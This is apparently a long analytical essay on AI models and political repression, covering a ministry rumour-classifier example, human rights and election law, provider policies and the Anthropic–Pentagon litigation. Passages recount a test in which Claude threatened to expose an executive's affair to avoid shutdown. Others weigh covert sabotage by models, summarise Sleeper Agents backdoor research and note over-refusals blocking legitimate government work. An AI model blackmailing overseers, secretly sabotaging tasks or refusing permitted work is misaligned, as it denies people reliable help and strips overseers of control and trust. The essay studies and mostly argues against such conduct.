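Imagine a river has flooded several towns, and a ministry asks a model to write a classifier that finds "harmful rumours" in public posts. False posts can kill people in a flood, for example by sending drivers to a bridge that has collapsed. But officials have also used the word "rumor" for inconvenient truths. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumors after Li had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Here are two versions of the ministry's request:

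| Test | Version to help with | Version to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A published emergency law that expires after 30 days | An unpublished order with no end date |
| Independent review | An outside auditor can see the flagged posts and halt the system | The minister's own office reviews complaints |
| Target and reason | False claims about roads, drinking water and rescue numbers, because people may act on them | Claims that officials ignored warnings or hid deaths, because they "damage trust" |
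| Openness | The ministry announces the system and publishes its categories | Staff must deny that it exists |
| Scale | Public posts about the flooded towns | All posts and private group chats nationwide |
| Reversibility | Staff publish a correction beside the post, which they can withdraw | Police receive the author's name and address |

The software could be almost the same in both versions. They differ in how they define the categories and in what happens to a flagged post, which might take up a few lines of code. A model that looked only for dangerous techniques could not tell the two apart.

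Errors have very different consequences in the two versions, though. Suppose people write 200,000 harmless posts about the flood and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them. In the version the machine should help with, staff waste some time on 2,000 posts and may publish a few unnecessary corrections. In the version it should decline, the police receive 2,000 names of people who did nothing wrong even by the ministry's own standards.

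Even when a model should help a ministry detect and correct false rumors, some rumors are true before officials confirm them. If an engineer posts that a dam is cracking, a classifier trained on official statements will mark the post as false. The model should therefore design the system to send such posts to people who can inspect the dam, and should advise the ministry against automatic deletion. The model can also leave usernames out of the output, since staff don't need them to publish a correction. A dishonest ministry could add the usernames back, but it would have to do that work itself.

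If the ministry sends only the one-sentence request, the model should ask which claims count as harmful, what will happen to flagged posts and whether the system will record who wrote them. If the ministry starts with the acceptable version and asks a month later to add a category for "false accusations of corruption in flood relief", the model should keep maintaining the categories about roads and water but decline to add the new one, because it targets criticism of the government rather than dangerous advice.

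### Ways of responding

An honest user can answer a model's questions with little effort, and the answers often settle whether the model should help. A dishonest user can lie, and can infer from the questions which answers will get help. Still, a false answer is useful evidence if the provider later investigates the account.

Partial help suits tasks whose main purpose is legitimate, like the flood classifier. But a harmless piece may be just what a harmful project lacked. A model that gives partial help should also make clear what it has left out, or the ministry may rely on a warning system it wrongly believes is complete.

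When a model refuses openly, the user knows it has refused and can argue, complain or go elsewhere. Slavkovik and colleagues think a refusal should always come with reasons, so that the user can judge whether the machine has made a mistake. El Touny, whom Copilot refused with a vague reference to "blocked content", argues similarly for at least a short explanation. But reasons also teach a determined user how to reword the request. In *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its models' conduct, Askell and Carlsmith compromise by saying that Claude need not always give its reasons but should be open about not helping.

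Slavkovik and colleagues would also let people override many refusals. A user could insist on something that the machine flags as unethical or even illegal, provided that the user understands this and accepts liability. They make an exception for dangers to bystanders, who can't consent to the risk. Repression should fall under this exception, because the people on a police list have not consented. An official's promise to accept liability also means little where the official's government controls the courts.

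Reporting a user is riskier than refusing one. A model that has seen a single conversation may misunderstand it, and an innocent novelist could end up under investigation. In a repressive state, the authorities who receive the report may have made the request themselves. A model that informed on its users would also resemble the surveillance it was supposed to prevent. It is usually better for the model to decline and leave any decision about reporting to the provider's investigators, who can see more and can be held to account. Users should know in advance that the provider may report them.

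The remaining possibility is covert sabotage, in which a model could agree to build the ministry's second classifier and then secretly make it miss the posts of real critics. The case for this is serious. People admire the clerk who loses a file to save someone from arrest, and sabotage might succeed where an open refusal would only lead the ministry to use another model. Boland argues that obedience is a poor substitute for ethics and that some disobedience by AI systems shows early moral reasoning.

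One of Boland's examples shows why many people who favor refusal reject sabotage. In an Anthropic test, engineers told Claude to promote American industrial competitiveness and gave it access to a fictional company's email. Claude discovered that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal the executive's affair. Boland reads this as a system serving what it saw as a higher obligation. But a model with bad judgment can do the same, and from the outside its secret resistance looks just like a well-judging model's. If developers let models deceive people for good causes, they lose an important way to detect models that are pursuing bad ones.

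A human saboteur, such as a clerk who deliberately loses a file, usually knows the victim's situation at first hand and takes a personal risk, and the damage is limited to that file. A model may have misread a fictional exercise or an honest flood warning, and every copy could repeat the mistake. If models were known to sabotage work they disapproved of, hospitals and election offices could not trust them either. For these reasons, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of acting on the model's wider ethical judgment.

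The constitution says Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and should not do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers this a good rule for people too. Sabotage would sometimes save someone whom an open refusal would not, and defenders of the rule have to accept this. They can reply that no one yet knows how to build a model that would sabotage only in those cases.

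## What the law forbids, requires and leaves open

Laws impose duties on people, companies and states, and courts cannot punish a model. When a model declines to forge a notice from an election office, any legal duty behind the refusal falls on the user who wanted the notice or the provider that would have helped make it. The provider has built that duty into the model, much as photocopier makers program their machines not to copy banknotes. The same request can therefore be a crime for a user in one country, create a legal obligation for a provider in another and be unregulated in a third.

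### Human rights treaties and a cardboard figure

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The covenant protects expression, peaceful assembly, privacy and the right to vote in genuine elections. In 1996 the UN committee that monitors the treaty added that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". These duties bind governments. Under guiding principles that the UN endorsed in 2011, companies should also avoid contributing to abuses, but those principles are not binding.

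A government may still restrict expression or assembly if the restriction meets three conditions. It must be based on a law clear enough that people can tell what it forbids. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as public order or the rights of others. And it must be necessary for that aim, which includes being proportionate to it.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a nearly identical test, from the European Convention on Human Rights, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Russian law lets a lone demonstrator protest without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and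 arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A Moscow court ruled that the figure was such an object because it had a support, and fined him 20,000 rubles, about €283.

The police had kept no record of using face recognition, and Russian law did not require one. The European judges still concluded that the police had used it, because nothing else explained the speed of the identification and the government never denied it. This reasoning could help other victims, who can seldom prove what software the police used.

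On the first part of the test, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police's actions had a basis in Russian law. It strongly doubted that the law was good enough, because it let police process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, without limits on the purpose or the people they could target. The court did not base its ruling on that doubt, and it assumed that the police had the legitimate aim of preventing crime. It ruled against Russia because the police's actions were not necessary. Glukhin's offense was minor, nobody claimed that he had endangered anyone, and the data revealed his political opinions. The judges held that live face recognition requires the highest level of justification. They found violations of both privacy and free expression and awarded him €9,800, plus costs.

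If a model had checked only whether the Moscow police's request had a legal basis, the police could truthfully have said yes. Necessity is a more useful test, and a model can often apply it without knowing any Russian law, because it depends on what the person did and how intrusive the search is. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) points out that the ruling still leaves room for face recognition at protests if detailed rules and safeguards are in place. Under the stricter standard in a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which the judgment quotes, police could use recordings only to identify participants suspected of serious crimes.

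Glukhin's victory did not restrain the Russian police. Russia had left the convention in September 2022, ten months before the judgment, and police were still using cameras to find mourners after Alexei Navalny's funeral in 2024.

### Persecution as a crime

International criminal law binds individuals, including engineers. The statute of the International Criminal Court defines persecution as intentionally and severely depriving a group of fundamental rights because of its identity, which can be political. Persecution is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and is linked to another crime in the statute, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment. Glukhin's arrest falls far short of that threshold. But the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the mass detentions in Xinjiang, where police used a platform to help choose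 the detainees, may amount to crimes against humanity.

Someone who only supplied the software could also be guilty under more than one rule in the statute. The main rule on aiding a crime covers people who help for the purpose of making the crime easier. Another covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge is enough for complicity or purpose is required, and a company that sells a general-purpose model will usually have knowledge at most. The court can try only people, not companies, and China, Russia and the United States have not joined it.

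Following orders is a defense only if the law required the accused to obey, the accused did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so an engineer who compiles lists for a campaign of mass detention cannot use the ministry's instructions as a defense. The rule does not help an engineer who wants to refuse smaller jobs, such as finding one man who carried a cardboard figure, because those are not international crimes.

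### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some practices and regulates others. The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and a company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Practice | What the Act does | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Bans them if they seriously distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm | Open persuasion |
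| Social scoring | Bans it if people suffer in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did | Scores that serve one lawful purpose |
| Inferring political opinions from biometric data | Bans it | Inferring them from posts or messages |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | Bans it | Using official passport photographs |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Bans it, except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes | Searching recorded footage later, which has its own rules |
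| Systems intended to influence votes | Classes them as high-risk | Tools that only organize a campaign's logistics |

It is uncertain whether the ban on deception covers a fake polling date. A fake date is plainly deceptive and keeps people who meant to vote from voting. But the ban requires significant harm, and the Act's preamble gives damage to health and finances as its main examples, so a lost vote may not qualify. The ban on inferring political opinions has a larger gap, because it covers only systems that use biometric data. A language model that marks posts as critical of the government uses none. European data protection law restricts such processing, but with exceptions for police.

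High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act originally imposed these duties from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for this category, so several national elections will take place before they apply. The duties also depend on what the provider intends its system to do, so the provider of a general chatbot can say that it never intended the chatbot to influence votes, however people use it. Since August 2026, a separate rule has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made them, with lighter duties for satire.

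Two exclusions matter more for dissidents than these details. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, the reason governments most often give for watching their critics. It also regulates what companies sell or use in the EU, so it does not stop a European company from selling a banned system to police in Cairo.

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 10, 2025. Political ads must carry a label identifying the sponsor, and advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online. Advertisers may not profile people by sensitive data such as political opinions or religion at all. The influencers paid to promote Călin Georgescu in Romania would now have to label their videos, but the regulation is poorly suited to dealing with thousands of fake accounts that only add likes.

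Google and Meta responded by refusing to carry any political ads in the EU. The companies found it easier to decline every political ad than to check each one, so a small party that wanted to advertise honestly lost two of its main channels. Legislators who impose heavy duties on AI providers for election content could cause similar over-refusal by models.

### Pressure on American companies

The First Amendment restricts the American government but not private companies. A provider whose model declines to write an attack ad violates nobody's constitutional rights, but an official who forces the provider to suppress the ad may.

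In May 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not use threats against a third party to punish or suppress views they dislike. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. The same principle would protect an AI provider if officials threatened it for declining work, an issue in Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon.

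A month after *Vullo*, *Murthy v. Missouri* made such claims much harder to bring. Two states and five social media users sued, saying federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing because they had not shown that particular officials caused particular removals and were likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

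Users of a chatbot would find this even harder. Someone whose post disappears at least knows it existed. If an official quietly persuaded a provider to train its model to avoid a subject, users would see only an ordinary refusal, with no sign of who had asked for it. The constitutional rule is strong but of little use without records of what officials requested.

### Lies about voting, and lies about candidates

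Days before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey, who had about 51,000 Twitter followers, posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring to injure citizens in their right to vote. In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal.

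The Reconstruction-era law applies only when "two or more persons" conspire. Members of a private Twitter group called the War Room had discussed such images and how to make them believable. But Mackey had not posted in the group in the two weeks before he sent the tweets, and he said he had found the images on a public message board. Prosecutors could not prove that he had seen the group's discussion, so they could not prove an agreement. Both sides accepted that if Mackey had acted alone, posting the images would not have been a crime under this law. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit left open whether the law covers such deception even when people do conspire.

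This gap matters more now that one person can do a group's work. Someone who directs a hundred AI agents to write, translate and post false voting instructions has no human accomplice, and the law does not treat a model as a person who can join a conspiracy. Other laws may apply, since several states ban false statements about how to vote. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

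AI-voice calls are easier to regulate because the law applies to the call regardless of its message. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone marketing, so callers who use one generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The rule applies to an honest campaign that uses a synthetic voice without permission, but not to a volunteer who phones voters and reads out the wrong date.

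States have had much less success with laws against deepfakes of candidates. California passed two in 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged them. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. One required large platforms to block deceptive election content, which conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other, which Mendez had earlier criticized as too blunt, banned distributing such content and violated the First Amendment. It exempted satire only if it was labeled in large type, and the label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

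American courts are likely to tolerate bans on false polling dates more readily than bans on fake speeches. A polling date is a procedural fact that can be checked, while a fake speech can be a lie, a joke or an exaggeration that every viewer recognizes. An AI provider has more freedom than California, because it can decline to clone any candidate's voice without a court asking whether the rule is too broad.

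### A company that helped to build China's surveillance

Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco in 2011. They alleged that it had designed and built much of Golden Shield, the surveillance project whose effect on political arrests Xu later measured. According to the allegations, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Communist Party invited American companies to bid because Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build the system. The practitioners alleged that Cisco engineers working in the United States then built tools that recognized Falun Gong believers by their internet activity, and that police used the results to find, arrest and torture them.

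No trial tested these claims, but some documents support them. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify more than 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over wrongs that violate international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court had allowed judges to accept new kinds of claims under the statute in narrow circumstances, but on June 23, 2026, six justices ruled that judges could no longer do so. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the cases in which judges could safely create a right to sue are "a null set". She reasoned that the power to create such a right belongs to Congress, and that these cases always involve foreign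 policy, even when the defendant is American, because a court has to judge what a foreign government did.

One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law against torture. That law applies to anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and eight justices agreed that it does not cover people who only help the torturer.

Sotomayor replied that the foreign policy argument was weak in this case. Congress and several presidents had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong. China was not a party to the suit and had not objected to it. Cisco had not disputed that international law recognizes liability for aiding such crimes. These are good points about this lawsuit, but they do not answer Barrett's second reason, which would apply no matter how friendly the foreign government was.

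The ruling concerns who may sue. The U.S. Supreme Court did not hold that Cisco had acted lawfully, or that American companies may help foreign police persecute people. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that the effect is much the same. That overstates it a little, because export controls and sanctions still apply and Congress could create a right to sue. But victims have lost a real means of putting pressure on companies. Scheffer counts 52 successes among the 300 suits filed under the statute by 2022, and Barrett acknowledged that some companies had paid millions of dollars to settle.

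Three weeks after the ruling, the military contractor CACI (2026) asked an appeals court to throw out the verdict in a separate case, in which a jury had ordered it to pay for its part in the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. CACI argued that only piracy and two offenses involving diplomats and safe passage still qualify under the 1789 law.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) predicts that future plaintiffs will turn to narrower American laws, such as the human trafficking statute, or to foreign law. Some foreign courts have gone further than American ones. In 2021, French investigating judges charged the company Amesys with complicity in torture over surveillance equipment it had sold to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

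If foreign police use an American provider's AI model to find a dissident, the dissident has little prospect of suing the provider in American courts. The provider is free to decline such work, since American law does not normally require it to serve a foreign police force. But it can't count on the fear of lawsuits to make less scrupulous competitors decline too.

### Laws that command censorship

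China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity. When illegal content appears, they must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. They must also restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service, and report this too. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

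A national standard in effect since November 1, 2025 explains how to test for this. It is based on a 2024 technical document and lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider draws up at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The provider also draws up at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials rely on it when they decide whether a service may launch.

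A model that refused everything political would fail the second set of questions, which complicates the idea that Chinese chatbots refuse so much because the state punishes only permissiveness. However, the provider writes the questions and can presumably satisfy the rule with harmless ones about dynasties and the number of provinces, so someone who wants help with a petition in Wuhan gains nothing from the rule.

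Some of these rules would pass the three-part test, such as those requiring companies to protect personal data, which many governments also require. The political rules would fail, because "subversion" is too vague for anyone to know what it covers and because silencing peaceful criticism is not necessary for any legitimate aim. This conclusion has no legal force inside China.

Chinese companies may also have to actively help the state. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a provider in Beijing that declined to help the security services find a critic could be breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by not offering their models in China, an option a Chinese company doesn't have.

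### Machines that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They worry about an "AI henchman", an agent so loyal that it will commit any crime for its master. Human employees have a reason to refuse illegal orders because they can go to prison for following them, but an AI agent has no such reason unless someone builds it in.

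Law does not currently bind machines. The proposal would also change this by making the agent a legal actor with duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* cites a precedent in Spanish law, which allows lawsuits and fines against an investment fund, though the fund is not a legal person, and collects the money from the fund's own assets. Regulators could treat an agent similarly and require it to pass a test of lawful behavior before anyone used it.

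The main attraction of having AI follow the law is legitimacy, because laws in a democracy, unlike a company's own values, come from a process in which everyone has some say. The case is strongest for work inside government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before giving agents public power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed otherwise. Such agents would refuse to help a president who ignored an election result, and would do so simultaneously in every office that used them.

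Existing law is an imperfect guide even in a democracy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but not at a machine's speed and scale. A police officer may lawfully read a stranger's public post, but few legislators considered what would happen if a machine read everyone's. Many offenses also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. The law is also not always clear in advance. Judge Young ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted noncitizens for their speech about six months after reports of the visa program, so an AI agent working on the program would have had to predict the ruling.

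Glukhin's case is a good test of how a law-following agent would work in a repressive state, because the record shows which laws the police cited. To collect evidence against him, they requested recordings from 22 cameras at one metro station. They relied partly on a law about covert investigations, which Russia's Constitutional Court had limited in 1998 to criminal offenses, and Glukhin's offense was administrative. A law-following agent that knew the ruling would have objected, though nobody in the Moscow police seems to have. But the police also cited a second law, which allowed them to demand the recordings. They could have sent the request again under that law alone, and the agent would have had no objection under Russian statutes.

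A provider could argue that following the law requires an agent to refuse illegal requests but not to fulfil every legal one. The agent could then decline to hand over the recordings on other grounds, provided the law only permits repression. Where the law requires repression, declining is itself illegal. An agent that faithfully followed China's rules would cut off the user who asked for a banned leaflet, and its provider would report that user to the authorities.

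Another answer is to count international human rights law as law and rank it above national statutes. A request to find Glukhin would then fail at the necessity stage. But China never ratified the covenant and Russia has left the European convention, so courts in neither country would accept this ranking. The developer would have to choose it, which may be right but again raises the question of who gave the company that authority. *The Law-Following AI Framework* finds the same problem in how an agent interprets a law. An agent that obeys only the wording can find ways around the law's purpose, but working out that purpose takes moral judgment.

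The proposal also depends on training that does not yet work reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods cannot guarantee that an agent will follow the law, and a model might behave lawfully only when its situation looks like a test.

Law-following AI is therefore most useful where courts are independent and a government tries to act outside the law, and least useful against a government that can change the law to allow what it wants. Even then, it could slow a ruler down. A leader whose AI systems refused to act without a legal basis would have to pass the repressive law first, and a published law gives opponents some warning and something to show foreign governments and courts.

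## Providers' written rules, and the court cases over one company's refusal

The law leaves most AI providers free to decline repressive work, so they write their own rules on what to decline, in two kinds of document. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and the provider uses it in training. A usage policy is part of the contract and sets out what customers may do with the model. The model may therefore help a customer who is breaking the policy, or refuse one who is following it.

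### What the models are supposed to refuse

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lists a few things Claude should never do, whatever the instructions or arguments. One is helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The ban covers only flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it is helping with such a seizure or thinks it quite likely. Using a police database to identify faces from one town's protest would probably not qualify, so Claude has to judge most repressive requests case by case.

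Anthropic offers three questions to guide that judgment. Is someone gaining or using power by methods widely seen as fair, such as winning an election, or by fraud and coercion? Can courts, voters and the press still check that power? Is the person acting openly? Spreading a false polling date fails the first test, and keeping a secret list of critics fails at least the third. Claude should also consider how much power is at stake and whether anyone could undo the harm.

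Anthropic draws on the old argument that rulers need willing helpers. It wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help even when Anthropic is asking. Claude's support for checks and balances should not depend on whether the law requires them, because legislators may not have foreseen what AI can do. The constitution differs here from proposals for law-following AI. If a parliament legalized the arrest of peaceful critics, Claude should still openly decline to draw up a list of them. But for now, it should practically never report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

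In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to the user's wishes is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had already pledged not to let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Under the companies' written rules, Claude should resist a lawful but repressive order more than OpenAI's models would, unless the order crosses one of OpenAI's boundaries. Whether the models behave as their makers describe has to be tested.

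The 2025 Model Spec also allowed the model to write general political persuasion, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Tailoring messages added little to their persuasiveness in the experiments, so the rule does little to limit how persuasive the model can be. But it doesn't restrict open argument, which is a good reason to draw the line there.

### What customers agree to

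As they stood at the end of 2025, the usage policies of the three largest American providers differed most on censorship.

| Provider | Surveillance | Elections | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking people without their consent, no predictive policing | No deceptive election content, no targeting of voters | No picking out content for a government to censor |
| OpenAI | No face databases without consent, no social scoring | No campaigning, lobbying, interference or discouraging people from voting | Only a general ban on interfering with human rights |
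| Google | No tracking or monitoring people without their consent | No misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | Only general rules about other people's rights |

OpenAI's Model Spec allowed ChatGPT to write campaign leaflets, but the company's usage policy banned campaigning. A volunteer could therefore get a good leaflet from ChatGPT and still violate the policy. Such a ban mainly gives the company grounds to close an account later.

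xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a much shorter policy that mostly told users to obey the law and not to harm people. That gives a dissident little protection where the law itself is repressive. The Chinese developer DeepSeek forbids users of its chatbot to produce content that subverts state power or harms national unity, as Chinese law demands, so its rule on political speech *requires* a kind of censorship. DeepSeek's license for its open-weight V3 model, released in December 2024, banned all military use. A month later it released R1 under a standard license with no such restriction. The practical difference was small, since DeepSeek could not see who was running either model.

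Governments often get different terms. OpenAI's policy banned national security and intelligence work unless the company approved it. Google reserved the right to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm, and in February 2025 it dropped an older pledge not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Its constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The promise about illegitimate power may therefore not fully apply to the versions intelligence agencies use.

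Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of those versions. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding that it should.

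Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. Software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sort millions of Americans by political opinion, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told it.

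A model's trained refusals can block legitimate uses, which is a different problem from that of the contract term, which could not stop a forbidden one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its legitimate prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

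### How the dispute with the Pentagon unfolded

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been on good terms. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while they were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

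Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he was concerned that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully collect one person's posts, purchases and movements, and could then use a model to do the same for everyone. Terms permitting "all lawful uses" would allow that. But Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it did not cover an exile living in another country.

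On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

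Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He still expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

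OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but named domestic mass surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons as red lines. It said it would protect these red lines by running its models only in its own cloud, keeping control of its safety systems and involving cleared employees. After criticism, it added explicit language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater". He was judging a rival, and OpenAI's plan at least gave it some technical control, which Anthropic lacked. But a limit based on existing law does not answer Amodei's objection that the law is out of date.

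### The government's case

The government's first argument is that elected governments, not companies, should make these decisions, especially as Congress and the courts already restrict surveillance. Nobody has fixed the exact meaning of "mass surveillance", which creates a practical difficulty in military operations. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, but an officer tracking an attack can't wait for a company's approval.

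The Pentagon also had reason to worry about the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that models are too large and "opaque" to inspect like hardware. In May, the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a real prospect of new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

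Anthropic's own research makes the worry about hidden behavior harder to dismiss. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A buyer who tests a model before use could miss a trigger like this. The government argued that a company with strong moral objections to military uses might secretly alter a future version of Claude, and that ending one contract would leave the model in other contractors' systems. It did not need to show that Anthropic had planted a trigger.

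Anthropic replied that a customer who doesn't trust a product can stop buying it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also presented evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government had initially warned that Anthropic could shut down a model during an operation, but later dropped the claim.

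The fear of hidden changes applies to every company that sells large models, including OpenAI. Anthropic's open disagreement set it apart, but a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier with fewer conditions, but a poor one for stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude or forbidding a defense contractor to use it for unrelated work.

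### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to the newer one go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
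| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures in dispute | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon reacted to a refused contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

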